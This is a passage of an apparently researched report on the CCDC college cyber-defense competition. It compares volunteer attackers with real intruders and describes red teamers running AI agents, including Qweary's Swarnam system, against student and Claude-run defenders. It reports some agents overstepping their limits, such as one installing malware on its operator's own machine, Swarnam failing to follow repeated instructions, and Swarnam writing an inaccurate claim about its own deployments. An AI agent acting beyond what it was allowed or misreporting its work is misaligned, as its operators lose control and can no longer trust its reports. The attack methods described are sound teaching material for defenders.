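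The volunteers also know a lot before they start. Every blue team has the same network, and according to Cobalt Strike's account of the 2013 final, the attackers received their list of likely passwords because a colleague's self-spreading program was banned.

Some real criminals have a comparable head start. One group breaks into many organizations by crude methods, such as malicious advertisements, and hands access to a second group that does the serious damage. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group often installs the second group's preferred tools during the original break-in. Earlier break-ins of this kind were the most common way into ransomware victims, at 30% of cases.

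This division of labor closely resembles that of the national red team, where "shell sherpas" hold access to every network and pass it to the cells. A ransomware operator who receives working access and a set of installed tools is in a similar position to a cell member ten minutes into the national final. The defenders' position is much less realistic, because students know that an attack will begin when the competition starts, while a company usually learns of an attack afterwards.

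### Two tests of real organizations

Professional red teams, whether hired or official, are a useful comparison because they also mean no harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests organizations at their request. In one advisory, CISA says its red team copies sophisticated intruders, measures how long they could stay in a network, and then helps the defenders improve.

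On August 25, 2026, CISA published the results of two simultaneous exercises. One involved a government organization and the other a water sector organization, and CISA named neither (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*).

*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the red team found a web application at the government organization that still had its default password. The team used the application to send phishing emails from a trusted internal address and gained access to four workstations. A badly configured certificate system then let the team pose as administrators. The team reached every sensitive business system it had targeted, and the organization found out only when CISA told it.

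The security staff had received alerts about the attack, but these were hidden among thousands of false alarms, some marked as more serious than the real alerts. The staff eventually looked at one set of alerts the red team had caused. They couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did, so they recorded the alerts as a false alarm. The red team knew this because it was reading the staff's email.

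The water organization did much better at the start. Three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security staff isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team tried again with help from IT contacts who knew about the exercise, and the defenders stopped that too. The contacts then gave the red team a machine with the access it would have had if it hadn't been caught, which CISA calls an "assume breach" model. From there, the red team took control of the organization's accounts, entered its cloud systems and reached a machine on the way to the industrial controls. The defenders noticed and isolated that machine.

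These exercises help justify some of CCDC's apparent shortcuts. Professionals got into a real organization in 2026 through a default password. The certificate mistake resembles one that attackers exploited at Iowa State's contest that February. Giving attackers a foothold is also respectable practice when the aim is to test what happens after they get in, and CCDC organizers do roughly this by letting the red team in during the first few minutes.

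The water organization's contacts provided the foothold only after its security staff had caught the first attempts, and the staff got credit for catching them. Students rarely get that chance in CCDC's opening attack. According to Starks's headline, the water organization passed the test, while Paganini's describes both organizations as fully compromised. Both descriptions are fair, since the first concerns detection and the second concerns how far the attackers eventually got. A CCDC penalty list like the one used in 2012 would record only how far they got and would penalize both organizations equally for administrator access.

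### After the break-in

The volunteers most resemble real intruders once they are inside the network. Like CISA's team, which read the security staff's email, they use what the defenders leave exposed and adapt their plans. CISA's attackers at the water organization also forged the same kind of master credential that Qweary kept in reserve at the 2026 final.

The volunteers' tools also resemble those of real intruders. Of the malware families Mandiant saw in 2025, 36% were backdoors and 10% were droppers, the two kinds of software that CCDC red teams spend most of their preparation on. Cobalt Strike's implant had been the most common family for five straight years before it fell to fourth place. Mudge's promotion of Cobalt Strike, his own program, among the volunteers looks less harmful because students were learning to recognize a tool that real intruders used heavily, at least until 2025.

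Students who face layered persistence also learn a lesson that applies at work. In 2013 the blue team Mudge was attacking moved its website from a Windows machine to a Linux one, which should have removed anything hidden in Windows. But the students copied over the website's files, including a backdoor the organizers had planted, and Mudge used it to get into the new server. A company that rebuilds a server from its old files can make the same mistake.

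Theft followed by damage is also a common criminal pattern, and it can happen quickly. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which a second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection. That group later destroyed the backups and used ransomware on Windows machines and the servers that manage virtual machines. An attack that is well under way by lunchtime on the first day therefore isn't unrealistic in itself.

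### Damage, money and getting caught

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Its operators increasingly attack whatever a company would use to recover, including backups, the systems that manage logins, and the software that runs virtual machines. The national red team did something superficially similar when it wiped directory servers and got its implants into snapshots.

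CCDC attackers resemble real intruders less than they seem to, because they must stay inside the competition environment. They can ruin the students' own snapshots, but the organizers keep a clean copy of every machine and will restore it, sometimes for a charge. A ransomware group would go after that copy first. Students therefore get practice at painful recoveries, but not at recovering after the clean copy is lost.

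Criminals also need a reason to do damage. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and that those who did paid a median of $139,875. An intruder who permanently deletes a billing database, as Qweary did in the closing minutes of the 2026 final, can't sell it back to the victim. CCDC attackers publish stolen card numbers on the victim's website because the students lose a lot of points for it, whereas a thief would have better uses for the numbers.

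CCDC's attackers want students to find them eventually, which is a common complaint about the competition, but many criminals also want to be found once they are ready. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Across all cases, victims first heard from the attackers 14% of the time and found the evidence themselves 52% of the time. Unlike these criminals, the volunteers may reveal themselves before they have what they came for, with a prank or a noisy program, because they want the students to learn something.

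The volunteers are probably bolder than a spy would be because they lose less when they are caught. A volunteer who loses an implant orders another, and one who is "arrested" at the Mid-Atlantic regional loses only 20 minutes. A spy whose hidden access is discovered may lose months of work and have to replace tools that defenders everywhere can now recognize. A student who sees few signs of an intruder at CCDC can therefore reasonably suspect that there aren't many intruders, but it would be dangerous to assume the same at a company that spies are targeting.

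Real intruders can also give up on a target. If Larkfield's students lock down the web shop, the cell assigned to them keeps trying until Sunday, but an ordinary thief would probably move on to one of the many companies with weaker defenses. CISA warned in November 2026 that AI attack tools let such thieves target more organizations with the same techniques (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). CCDC therefore makes the average criminal seem more persistent than he is, and it makes good defenses seem less worthwhile because students never see attackers give up.

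### Can a weekend stand in for months?

Supporters of CCDC can reply that its organizers compress the attack into a weekend on purpose. Nobody could keep eight students at their keyboards for 14 days, the median time that intruders went unnoticed in the breaches Mandiant investigated in 2025. Students can still learn from a shortened attack, just as pilots learn from practicing an engine failure in a simulator without flying the whole route.

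A competition's short schedule can still be realistic for anything that depends mainly on the order of events. An intruder breaks in, hides, steals and destroys in the same order whether the attack takes two days or two months. Students who rebuild a directory server while customers complain are doing real recovery work, and the time pressure makes it more realistic because a company that has just lost its servers is also in a hurry.

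The compressed schedule works less well for detection. Over two eight-hour days of competition, each hour represents about 21 hours of a typical 14-day intrusion, or about 183 hours of an intrusion by spies. An implant that checks in every half hour would do so 32 times during the competition. Over a 14-day intrusion it would check in 672 times, but among far more ordinary traffic and with nobody expecting it.

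Suppose the real Larkfield gets 2,000 security alerts a day and an intruder causes one of them. The staff can look into 100, which they pick more or less at random. They have a 5% chance of picking the intruder's alert on any given day, and roughly even odds of picking one within two weeks. In a competition, the same network might produce 40 alerts by lunch, ten of them from the red team. Students can look into all 40, and they know that some must be real. CCDC students therefore do very little of the staff's hardest task, which is deciding which alerts deserve attention.

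An exercise can reproduce the volume of alerts that real defenders must sort through. *DEFENGRAPH* (Wang, Moore et al., 2026) describes five days of live attacks on a simulated port, with six professional attackers and eight defenders. The monitoring software raised more than 6.1 million alerts, or about 150,000 per defender per day. CCDC organizers don't need that many, but a few thousand harmless alerts would make students choose which to investigate.

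In real intrusions, the logs of the break-in may also be deleted before anyone notices it. Mandiant's cases involving one quiet backdoor lasted 393 days on average, and companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. By the time anyone noticed, the record of the break-in would have been gone for about ten months. CCDC students who have copied their logs somewhere safe can always read back to the first minute of the competition. They get good practice at reconstructing an attack, but none at telling a customer that no one will ever know what the intruder took.

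Compressing an attack into a short competition is sensible for training people to respond to one, but the results are a poor basis for judging how soon they would notice an attack. Students who find an implant within two hours of a start time they knew in advance haven't shown that they would find one within two weeks when they aren't expecting an attack.

### What students can take to work

Restricting outgoing connections, the defense that Mudge thought hurt CCDC red teams most, is a habit worth keeping. When CISA's team reached the machine near the water organization's industrial controls, the team's software couldn't run properly because the machine had no outgoing internet access.

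Listing every machine and finding out what it does is also useful in a job. Good blue teams start doing this in the first few minutes, and the government organization's staff dismissed a real attack partly because they hadn't done it. Copying logs to a separate machine, asking how an intruder got in before rebuilding, and writing an account that a manager can follow are equally useful.

Students also need to unlearn other habits, such as blocking every unfamiliar address. Unusual activity is often an attack at CCDC but almost never is in an office. Students may also come to see removing an intruder from one machine as a small victory worth a report. Mandiant advises companies to treat even a routine malware alert as the start of a more serious attack, because hand-offs between criminal groups take seconds.

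The eight students also have more freedom than most security staff. They share a room, control the whole network, and can shut down a server without asking anyone. CISA blamed part of the government organization's failure on separate security groups with different tools and no shared view of the attack. Its analysts had no written procedure for raising an alarm, so they tended to wait when they were unsure. An inject could give students some practice with such limits by requiring them to get approval from a slow-to-answer manager before they disconnect a particular server.

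### What recorded attackers look like

Most of what is known about CCDC attackers comes from their own accounts. The GAMBiT project provides an example of better evidence. It is part of a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to study whether defenders can exploit attackers' errors of judgment.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who worked for two eight-hour days. Each attacker had a separate copy of the same company network, with about 40 machines and simulated employees who browsed the web and sent email. The attackers all started from the same machine with the same tools and received new objectives every four hours.

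The researchers recorded the network traffic, the alerts, and each keystroke and command on the attacker's starting machine. The attackers also kept notes and reported every hour on what they had meant to do and what they did. A reader can therefore see that an attacker spent 40 minutes on a dead end, and often why.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 148 people took the skills test required of attackers, 100 passed and 61 finished the exercise. It lists 22 attackers in the last experiment, while the other paper lists 20. CCDC red teams choose people largely by acquaintance and reputation. This may work just as well, but it doesn't let outsiders compare the attackers at two events.

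GAMBiT also had a comparison group. The researchers planted misleading cues, such as accounts whose names wrongly suggested administrator rights, in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Attackers who met the cues did not get as far into the network, aimed fewer of their commands at machines on the real route to the target, and set off more alerts. The difference in how far they got only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495), and the groups worked in different months, so the result needs to be replicated. The records from a typical CCDC would not allow this comparison at all.

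In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) sorted the network alerts from 33 attackers into 1,964 uses of known techniques, of which 71% were looking around the network. Only 13 attackers showed signs of moving from one machine to another, three of stealing data, and one of setting up persistence. At CCDC, by contrast, volunteers set up persistence within minutes and spend about half their effort on it, by one volunteer's estimate.

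Part of the gap comes from the method, since a quiet change to a machine's settings may cause no network alert, and an earlier GAMBiT analysis did find persistence in the attackers' own notes. But neither GAMBiT paper mentions human defenders, and an attacker whom nobody is trying to remove has little need for five ways back in. The volunteers probably set up so many largely because students restore machines and change passwords all weekend. A real intruder in an organization like the government one CISA described, where nobody responded, could manage with far fewer.

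In CCDC, unlike in GAMBiT, teams of attackers and defenders react to each other. If the roughly 30 attackers at the 2026 final worked two eight-hour days, they put in about 480 hours, around half of GAMBiT's total. Nobody seems to have recorded those hours in as much detail as GAMBiT's.

*Battle Ground* (Savin, Asseri and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers already use contest data as a substitute for real malicious traffic, and that some collegiate competitions have released network recordings and logs. It also mentions the objection that hacking contests weren't designed to measure human performance. A traffic recording shows that a connection took place, but it rarely shows what the attacker was trying to do, or whether a blue team was spared because its attacker was taking a break.

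Even a complete recording may not show which attack led to which alert and response. From the millions of alerts in the port exercise, Wang and colleagues could confirm only 55 cases that linked an attack, an alert and a defender's written response. Experts had to check the links afterwards because the defenders had written their responses by hand and one attack could set off many alerts. A CCDC organizer who wants usable data could begin with one cell of willing volunteers, record their screens and commands, and have them note their goals every hour.

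Even then, the data would describe professionals with permission to attack. GAMBiT's participants weren't criminals and had nothing to fear from being caught, so their patience and willingness to take risks may differ from a real intruder's, as the volunteers' do.

### Which intruders do they model?

CCDC volunteers are a good model of an intruder who already has administrator access and fights defenders to keep it. They are also a good model of a saboteur, because they destroy systems without profiting from it. That makes them less realistic as thieves, but students whose servers are wiped for a whole morning experience something close to real sabotage.

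The volunteers partly resemble ransomware groups. Competitions reproduce the shared access, the quiet theft, the sudden outage and the pressure to get the business running again. They usually leave out the employee who let the attackers in, the loss of the last clean backup and the decision about whether to pay. The volunteers are a worse match for criminals who try thousands of companies and rob the easiest, because the volunteers don't choose their victims or give up on them.

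Volunteers are a poor match for spies. Kutscher describes groups that hide in routers and similar devices, which ordinary security software can't monitor, and stay there for as long as possible. A volunteer can hide in the same devices, but only for a weekend. Beating the national red team therefore gives a blue team little evidence of how it would do against an intruder who stays silent for months.

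CCDC is also of little use for studying intruders who get in through a supplier or by being hired. Outside suppliers were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and students defending a single company can't inspect a supplier's network. Mandiant's figures include North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, and their cases had the same 122-day median as the espionage cases. These workers have genuine accounts, managers and a reason to be on the network, so there is no break-in for students to find.

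## Red team members working with AI agents

The 2026 season was the first in which CCDC attackers widely used AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and take many steps toward a goal. The Star reports that at the national final, Dan Borges had several working at once to put malicious software on a few dozen machines in a student team's network. "I can go fast, and I can go wide," he said. He typed the instructions and planned the next stage of the attack while the agents did the repetitive work.

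David Cowen and Evan Anderson delegated more to AI. They asked Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets the Claude model act on a computer, to organize and carry out elaborate attacks, and sometimes left the suite for coffee or sandwiches while it kept going. During one lunch, an agent detected that the defenders had installed new software. It looked up the software's default password, broke into the machine and passed the password to the other agents before Cowen came back and found out.

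In earlier years, a blue team could gain time by rebuilding a machine while the red team was eating. AI agents working for the red team remove much of that advantage. The defenders in this case were also AI agents, but students who left a default password on new software would have been just as exposed.

Cowen insisted that agents are only as good as the people using them. He and Anderson gave theirs specific tasks and tried to catch any serious mistakes. A narrow task limits what can go wrong while nobody is watching, but someone who has gone out for food can't stop a mistake.

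### How Swarnam works

The fullest account of an attacker's AI system comes from Qweary, who built one called Swarnam in the three weeks before the Western regional. It has eight agents that run on Claude Code. One coordinates the others, which handle jobs such as scanning networks, breaking in, keeping access and avoiding detection. The human attacker names a blue team and a machine, describes the goal as vaguely or precisely as they like, and decides how much the agents may do without asking.

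The agents communicate through shared files instead of sending each other messages. Qweary's reasons are that conversations between agents would have cost more than a locksmith could afford, and that agents that talk freely tend to start doing each other's jobs. Each agent therefore reads the files it needs, does its own work, writes down the result and stops.

| Shared file | What it records | How a colleague can use it |
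|---|---|---|
| Targets | The state of each machine and who has claimed it | Avoid attacking the same one |
| Passwords | Stolen user names and passwords | Log in without breaking in again |
| Persistence | Each hidden way back in and how to remove it | Regain lost access, clean up afterwards |
| Detected techniques | What the students have found and removed | Choose a different method |
| Operation log | What happened and when | Write reports and the debrief |

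Suppose a volunteer wants the customer database from one team's copy of Larkfield Supply's network, without stopping the web shop. The coordinator checks what the files already contain and assigns a job to the scanning agent, which finds the shop's login page and records it. A second agent reads the entry, logs in with the default password and adds it to the shared list. A third installs a backdoor and records its location. If the students remove the backdoor at 11:00 and the agents record that, a colleague who starts on the same machine at noon knows to try something else.

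Most of what Swarnam did at the regional was no more unusual than this, but it occasionally went further. When it couldn't break into one machine directly, it broke into a second, gained more control there, and used that machine's connection to complete the attack on the first. Qweary reports that such attacks surprised even the most experienced attackers on the team.

To prepare Swarnam, Qweary also had agents search the Western region's recordings of network traffic from past events for typical network layouts, earlier red teams' methods, and the passwords and naming habits that recur from year to year. The agents focused most on the first half hour of the first day. After practice on lab networks, Swarnam had its first live test at the Pacific Rim regional, a week before the Western one.

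A patient person could have learned the same things from the recordings, but few volunteers have the time. Organizers who reuse passwords and naming schemes now reveal more than they used to, and students who rely on a new network being as unfamiliar to the attackers as it is to them may be mistaken.

Swarnam had eight agents but mostly did one thing at a time. The specialist agents couldn't operate the attack programs, so the coordinator ran each program for them and passed back the result. The design allowed Swarnam to scan one part of a network while trying passwords on another, but in practice it couldn't. About halfway through the first day of the final, the work became too much for one copy of Swarnam, and Qweary started a second.

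### Thirty findings in a day

On the first day of the Western regional, Qweary submitted more than 30 findings, or attack reports. Before Swarnam, five to ten had been a good result for a whole event, which probably lasted twice as long.

Swarnam very likely explains much of the increase, but it wasn't the only change. Qweary had most of a season's experience by then. The network had nearly twice as many scored services as at the earlier invitationals, so there was more to attack. At one of those invitationals, Qweary was also trying to track 45 blue teams instead of nine.

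The figure also depends on how many break-ins the attackers report. An attacker with a running log can report break-ins that nobody would previously have had time to write up. If Larkfield's attackers break into eight machines and report three, then get an AI system and report all eight, the number of findings more than doubles with no additional break-ins. To distinguish more break-ins from more reporting, an organizer would have to count the machines with markers on them as well as the reports.

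At the final, Swarnam's persistence file listed 44 entries on 13 machines, an average of more than three ways back into each machine. This is a lot of access for one cell to keep track of over two days. However, an entry shows only that the system recorded a way back in, not that it worked at any given time. The cell's score doesn't show how much Swarnam contributed either, because four people earned it against unusually strong students.

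### Four students with the system and four without

The Western red team included eight advanced cybersecurity students. Four used Swarnam and four didn't, which Qweary describes as an "organic comparison group." Qweary saw an immense difference in output between attackers who used the system and those who didn't, and everyone who used or watched it, from students to professionals, told Qweary the same. But the account includes no count of findings for either group.

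The students chose whether to use the AI system instead of being assigned at random. Those who chose an unfamiliar system two days before the end of a busy season may have been more confident attackers, or more used to working with language models, so they might have done better than the others even without it.

The two groups were also attacking the same nine blue teams, so they affected each other's results. Swarnam's users passed access to their colleagues, and a student working by hand could have scored using access that an agent had gained. A noisy attack by one student might also lead the defenders to fix a vulnerability that another was about to use. Under a rule like the 2012 Mid-Atlantic one, which penalized each method only once per machine, the first person to report a break-in would get the credit.

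Anthropic was paying for the red team's use of Claude and wanted to record it, so requests went through a logging system that didn't work smoothly for much of the first day. Swarnam also performed worse through the sponsored connection, which didn't load its instruction files automatically. Some students gave up and used simpler attacks, and others switched to their own accounts. The group counted as using Swarnam therefore included people who had it for only part of the event, which would make the system look weaker than it was. But its users also got much of Qweary's time and advice that day, which could make it look stronger.

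Qweary's account of the difference is also hard to rely on alone, because Qweary had built the system, written the proposal that got Anthropic to pay for more of its use, and set out to test a theory that AI would widen attackers' advantage over defenders. The account is more believable because it includes the setup trouble and suggests that the students working by hand may have learned more, but it can't replace a count.

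A better trial wouldn't need many more people if the effect really is immense. There are 70 ways to divide eight students into two groups of four. If the leader drew lots and the system made no difference, all four of its users would outscore all four of the others in only one of those divisions, or about 1.4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence. But if one talented student in the other group outscored the two weakest users, and the rest of the order stayed the same, a result at least as lopsided would occur by luck almost 6% of the time.

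Drawing lots wouldn't stop the students from affecting each other. To prevent that, each student would need a separate blue team to attack, perhaps at a practice event, with the setup finished and tested the day before. Someone other than the system's author should count the results.

### What the agents got wrong

While Borges's agents were spreading malware through the student network, one began installing it on Borges's own machine to find out what the malware could do. Borges laughed and called this "absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard," according to The Star.

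The incident was funny partly because so little was at stake. An attacker's computer may hold the passwords and connections for everything he has broken into, and a professional tester's may also hold a client's data. An agent with permission to install software on such a computer can do more damage than any student defender. The obvious precaution is to run agents on a machine with nothing else on it. Qweary gave Swarnam full access to a laptop at the Western regional, but wiped that laptop before and after each event.

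Swarnam's worst lapse at the final was harder to notice. It wasn't erasing the record of typed commands on the machines it entered, despite repeated instructions to do so. Qweary happened to be watching the screen and interrupted it. Before erasing anything, Qweary read through the record and found the password for the students' powerful account, the cell's best discovery of the weekend. If Qweary hadn't been watching, the students might have found a list of the attackers' commands instead.

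The attack was also noisy at times. A colleague posted some of the students' logs of the cell's activity, which showed a stream of badly formatted requests, each slightly different from the last. Qweary joked that the swarm had picked up its creator's habit of hitting a problem until it gives way. An agent can produce hundreds of failed requests, where a person might get bored after ten and try something subtler. This gives students a new pattern to look for, and it is easier to spot than a quiet implant.

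Two copies of the same AI system can get in each other's way. One might remove an account to cover its tracks while the other is logged in through it, or both might change the same setting and lock themselves out. Qweary describes this as a danger to plan for and doesn't report a clash at the final. To avoid one, the first copy wrote the second one's instructions, since it already had the record of what was under way. This is sensible, but it relies on that record being right. It would be safer to have a second person divide the machines between the two copies.

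Attackers also depended on a service that could fail without warning. The Western team had lost much of a day to the logging trouble, and Claude refused some requests at both events, most often requests involving simulated industrial control systems at the final. A cell therefore needs at least one person who can continue the work manually.

After the final, Swarnam congratulated its creator on taking it to the national stage "on its first deployment," although Qweary had already used it at two regionals. The error did no harm, but Swarnam had just written the 703-line debrief for the students and organizers. A wrong time or an invented weakness in the debrief could lead a team to practice the wrong thing, so one of the attackers should check it against the logs and the students' own notes before anyone relies on it.

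This happened in the spring of 2026, and models have improved since. Even then, Anthropic was restricting its newest model, Claude Mythos, to a few trusted organizations because it might help malicious hackers. Later agents will probably make fewer of these mistakes. Attackers may then watch them less, which would make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

### More ground for each attacker

The most immediate change is that one person can cover more. At the Western regional, where every volunteer attacked every team, Qweary could look up existing access to any of the nine networks, hand it to a colleague who needed it, or finish the last step of an attack that someone else was stuck on. Several volunteers could also share one set of files, so a newcomer wouldn't have to ask around to learn who had access to what. Red teams had been trying to keep track of this with notes and spreadsheets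 since at least 2013.

Ten volunteers with agents may well put more pressure on a defending team than 20 without, but nobody has measured how many volunteers without agents it takes to match one who has them. Comparing events from 2026 onward therefore requires knowing how many attackers used agents and for how long.

AI agents can also make coverage less even. After the final, Qweary wrote that the gap between attackers with AI and those without was still widening. That gap affects all the students at an event where everyone attacks every team, but at the final each cell has its own blue team, so some students face stronger opponents than others. The red team dealt with a similar problem in 2018 by putting the same package of implants on every network. It could now give every cell the same agents and budget, or at least record which cells had them.

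Someone also has to pay for the red team's AI use. Anthropic first offered $100 worth of Claude use for the whole Western red team, the same as for each student team. Qweary asked for about $100 per attacker, pointing out that the eight student teams could have as many as 48 people using Claude and that Anthropic's own defending team had no such limit. Anthropic raised its contribution. At Pacific Rim a week earlier, two volunteers had bought subscriptions with their own credit cards to use Swarnam, which made Qweary uncomfortable because the system was supposed to be free.

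Mudge's company had once supplied red teams with its attack software, but Anthropic had an even more central role at the Western regional. It gave both attackers and students access to its product, entered a team of its own, and recorded how the sponsored accounts on both sides were used. These records could be better data than CCDC has ever had. A red team leader should ask beforehand who will have access to them and whether the organizers will get a copy.

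Records of work with AI agents are also worth stealing. Vyrus, the attacker who broke into every student team's router at the Western regional, then reached the machines that held the teams' Claude credentials. He used the credentials to copy every conversation the teams had had with Claude during the competition, including questions about billing. An intruder who reads an assistant's chat history can learn what the defenders know, what worries them and what they plan to do next. Swarnam's shared files would be even more useful to an intruder, since they list the stolen passwords and every hidden way back in. CCDC students are not allowed to attack the red team, so the files are fairly safe during the competition. A professional red team using the same system for a client would need to protect the files as carefully as the client's own data.

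### Faster changes of pressure

When the leader of the Western red team wanted more or less pressure on a particular blue team, Qweary could adjust it almost instantly. Between other tasks, Swarnam was writing and scheduling attacks for the destructive last stage of the event.

The speed with which agents can be redirected could be their most useful feature for teaching. Suppose the red team leader learns at 10:30 that one Larkfield team has just restored its directory server for the third time and is close to giving up. Four attackers working by hand may take several minutes to hear about it, finish what they are doing and move to another machine. An attacker with agents can tell the agents to leave the server alone until 11:00 and work on something the students can handle in the meantime.

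Agents make it as easy to increase the pressure on students as to reduce it, and an agent working through a list of tasks won't stop because the students have left their keyboards. Scheduled attacks are a bigger worry, because one set up at 9:00 may still wipe the server at 10:45, after everyone has agreed to ease off. The red team leader should have a single list of running agents and scheduled attacks, and be able to stop them all at once.

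### More reports than the judges want

After the first day of the Western regional, the head of the gold team told the attackers to submit only findings that were new, creative or particularly damaging, probably because reports take so long to judge. If a judge needs two minutes to read a report, 20 attackers submitting five each would create three hours and 20 minutes of reading. At 30 reports each, the reading would take 20 hours.

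The instruction to report only new attacks saved the judges work, but it could have made the scores unfair to teams that were attacked early. For example, attackers might get into two teams' mail servers with the same factory password, one at 4:00 on Friday and the other at 10:00 on Saturday. The first team would lose points, while the second would lose none despite leaving the password in place longer, because by Saturday the attack would no longer be new enough to report.

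Red teams could instead submit each method once, with a list of the teams and machines on which it worked. Judges would read one explanation, and software could check the list against the markers on the students' machines. Agents that already log every break-in should be able to produce this list easily. Organizers would still need to agree on the format before the event, because agents will otherwise produce as many separate reports as the rules allow.

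### Who still learns to attack?

The Western region puts students on its red team partly so they can learn from professionals. Qweary thought the four who worked by hand may have gained deeper knowledge and skills than the four with Swarnam, and admitted being at risk of letting manual skills stall. Swarnam had closed the gap for Qweary between knowing that an attack should work and carrying it out before the defenders removed the access. Learning to do this by hand is frustrating, but it is also how attackers get faster.

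Novices are also the least able to tell when an agent is doing something foolish, and the Western students didn't always know how to redirect Swarnam. Borges, who has many years of experience, recognized a terrible idea as soon as he saw it. He told the New York Times, in a report that The Star reprinted, that asking agents to do something is easy, but working out how to get what you want from them is harder.

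A red team could have its newcomers carry out each kind of break-in once by hand, on one blue team's network, before an agent repeats it on the others. It could also require them to explain a finding to a colleague before submitting it. Both rules would slow the work a little, but that hardly seems a loss when judges are already asking for fewer reports. The students on the blue teams would benefit too, because red team members need to understand how an attack worked to explain it to them on Sunday.

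### Agents in a military exercise

By November 2026, military attackers were also training with AI agents. *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the introduction of agents at Crossed Swords, an exercise in offensive cyber operations that a NATO-affiliated research center runs from Tallinn, Estonia. The active phase lasted from November 2 to 6 and involved more than 250 people from over 40 countries (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*).

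The exercise also used Daybreak, an OpenAI program. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* presents Daybreak as a way to give trusted defenders advanced models for reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, and confirming and fixing weaknesses. It makes sense to use it in training attackers too, since confirming that a weakness is real is a step toward exploiting it. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO operators built and deployed their own agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. That exercise was probably Crossed Swords.

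A year earlier, the same exercise had run only a modest trial, using freely available models on a single server of limited power. Dall and Hladky (2025), who directed the 2025 edition, describe the trial in *Exercise Crossed Swords*. Participants planned an operation without AI and then with it. With AI, work that would have taken hours took seconds, but an expert had to check the answers and notice what was missing.

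In that trial, the same people worked under both conditions, which avoided one weakness of the Western comparison. But they always planned without AI first, so they knew the scenario and its documents better by the second attempt. Having half of them start with AI would have dealt with this, and a CCDC red team could do the same when trying out agents at a practice event.

Letting agents do the novices' work would do more harm at Crossed Swords than at CCDC, because Crossed Swords is meant to train its attackers. CCDC's attackers are there mainly to help the students learn, which they can do even if they learn little themselves. The military exercise also has commanders above its operators. In 2025 it had two cyber headquarters and legal advisers, and Teige describes the 2026 edition as testing the human decisions needed to keep AI-assisted operations under control. Qweary, by contrast, decided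 alone how much freedom to give Swarnam. A CCDC red team doesn't need a headquarters, but it could name one person who must approve anything an agent can't undo, such as wiping a database.

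## What the volunteers did when the defender was an AI

Between February 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic also entered teams of Claude agents as defenders in at least five CCDC events, where they secured the network and answered injects with little human help. The volunteer attackers treated these teams differently each time, so the placings are a good test of how much a result depends on the attackers.

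The 2025 placings come from Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), and the 2026 placings from Qweary and The Star.

| Event | AI team's place | Other teams it beat | What the attackers did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 (67%) | Attacked it less aggressively than the students |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 (38%) | Nothing reported |
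| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 (50%) | Used a decoy and a misleading message against it |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 (40%) | Assigned it two veterans with their own agents |

Anthropic also entered two AI teams in the 2026 Western qualifier, but Qweary doesn't give their placings.

The AI did best compared with the other teams at the qualifier, where the attackers attacked it least aggressively. The lighter attack may not be the only reason, because a qualifier also includes teams too weak to reach a regional.

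### Light pressure in 2025

Anthropic calls the February 2025 entry a preliminary experiment and doesn't explain why the attackers held back. Suppose they spent ten hours on a student team's copy of Larkfield Supply's network and took 1,200 points, but spent only three hours on the AI team's copy and took 600. The AI team would finish higher, even though it lost 200 points an hour and the students lost 120. Points lost per hour is also a rough comparison, because the easiest break-ins come first and a longer attack would probably have taken fewer points per hour from the AI too.

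Keane Lucas, an Anthropic researcher who entered Claude in several contests, later discussed them in a DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025). Its abstract lists fending off red team attacks at CCDC among Claude's unexpected wins. For the qualifier, this claim is hard to credit without knowing how many attacks Claude faced.

The March regional was a harder test, with 16 hours of competition against eight teams that had qualified. Anthropic reports that Claude's services withstood attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. The researchers also gave Claude a better version of the program it used to run commands, having accidentally given it an outdated one in February. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) identifies Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the company's most advanced available model that spring.

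Two of Claude's failures that season did not involve an attacker. In one, during a qualifier, its notes on the state of the network listed the website as down and turned into mock philosophy in praise of making everything inaccessible. Anthropic didn't fully understand why. Making everything inaccessible is a losing strategy at CCDC, where a locked service earns no points.

The other failure involved a server that played a text animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled Claude's working memory. The system then summarized that memory and passed the summary to a new copy of Claude, losing track of the login attempt in the process. A person could have stopped the animation with a keystroke, according to Axios. An attacker who knew about this weakness could have put the same animation on every machine, which would have delayed students by seconds but might have locked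 the AI out for the weekend.

### A boast and a reply

By 2026 some attackers had prepared for an AI opponent. Qweary designed Swarnam knowing that an AI team would be at the Western regional, and built in a report on how it behaved. Qweary had also been researching the weaknesses of AI blue teams. At the regional, Qweary planted an obvious extra account on the AI team's machines as a decoy.

On the second day, the organizers asked every blue team to print a message on a small thermal printer. The AI team didn't have one, so it used an ordinary printer and addressed a boastful letter to the red team. In the letter, the team listed the attacks it had caught and pointed out that the AI didn't need to rest.

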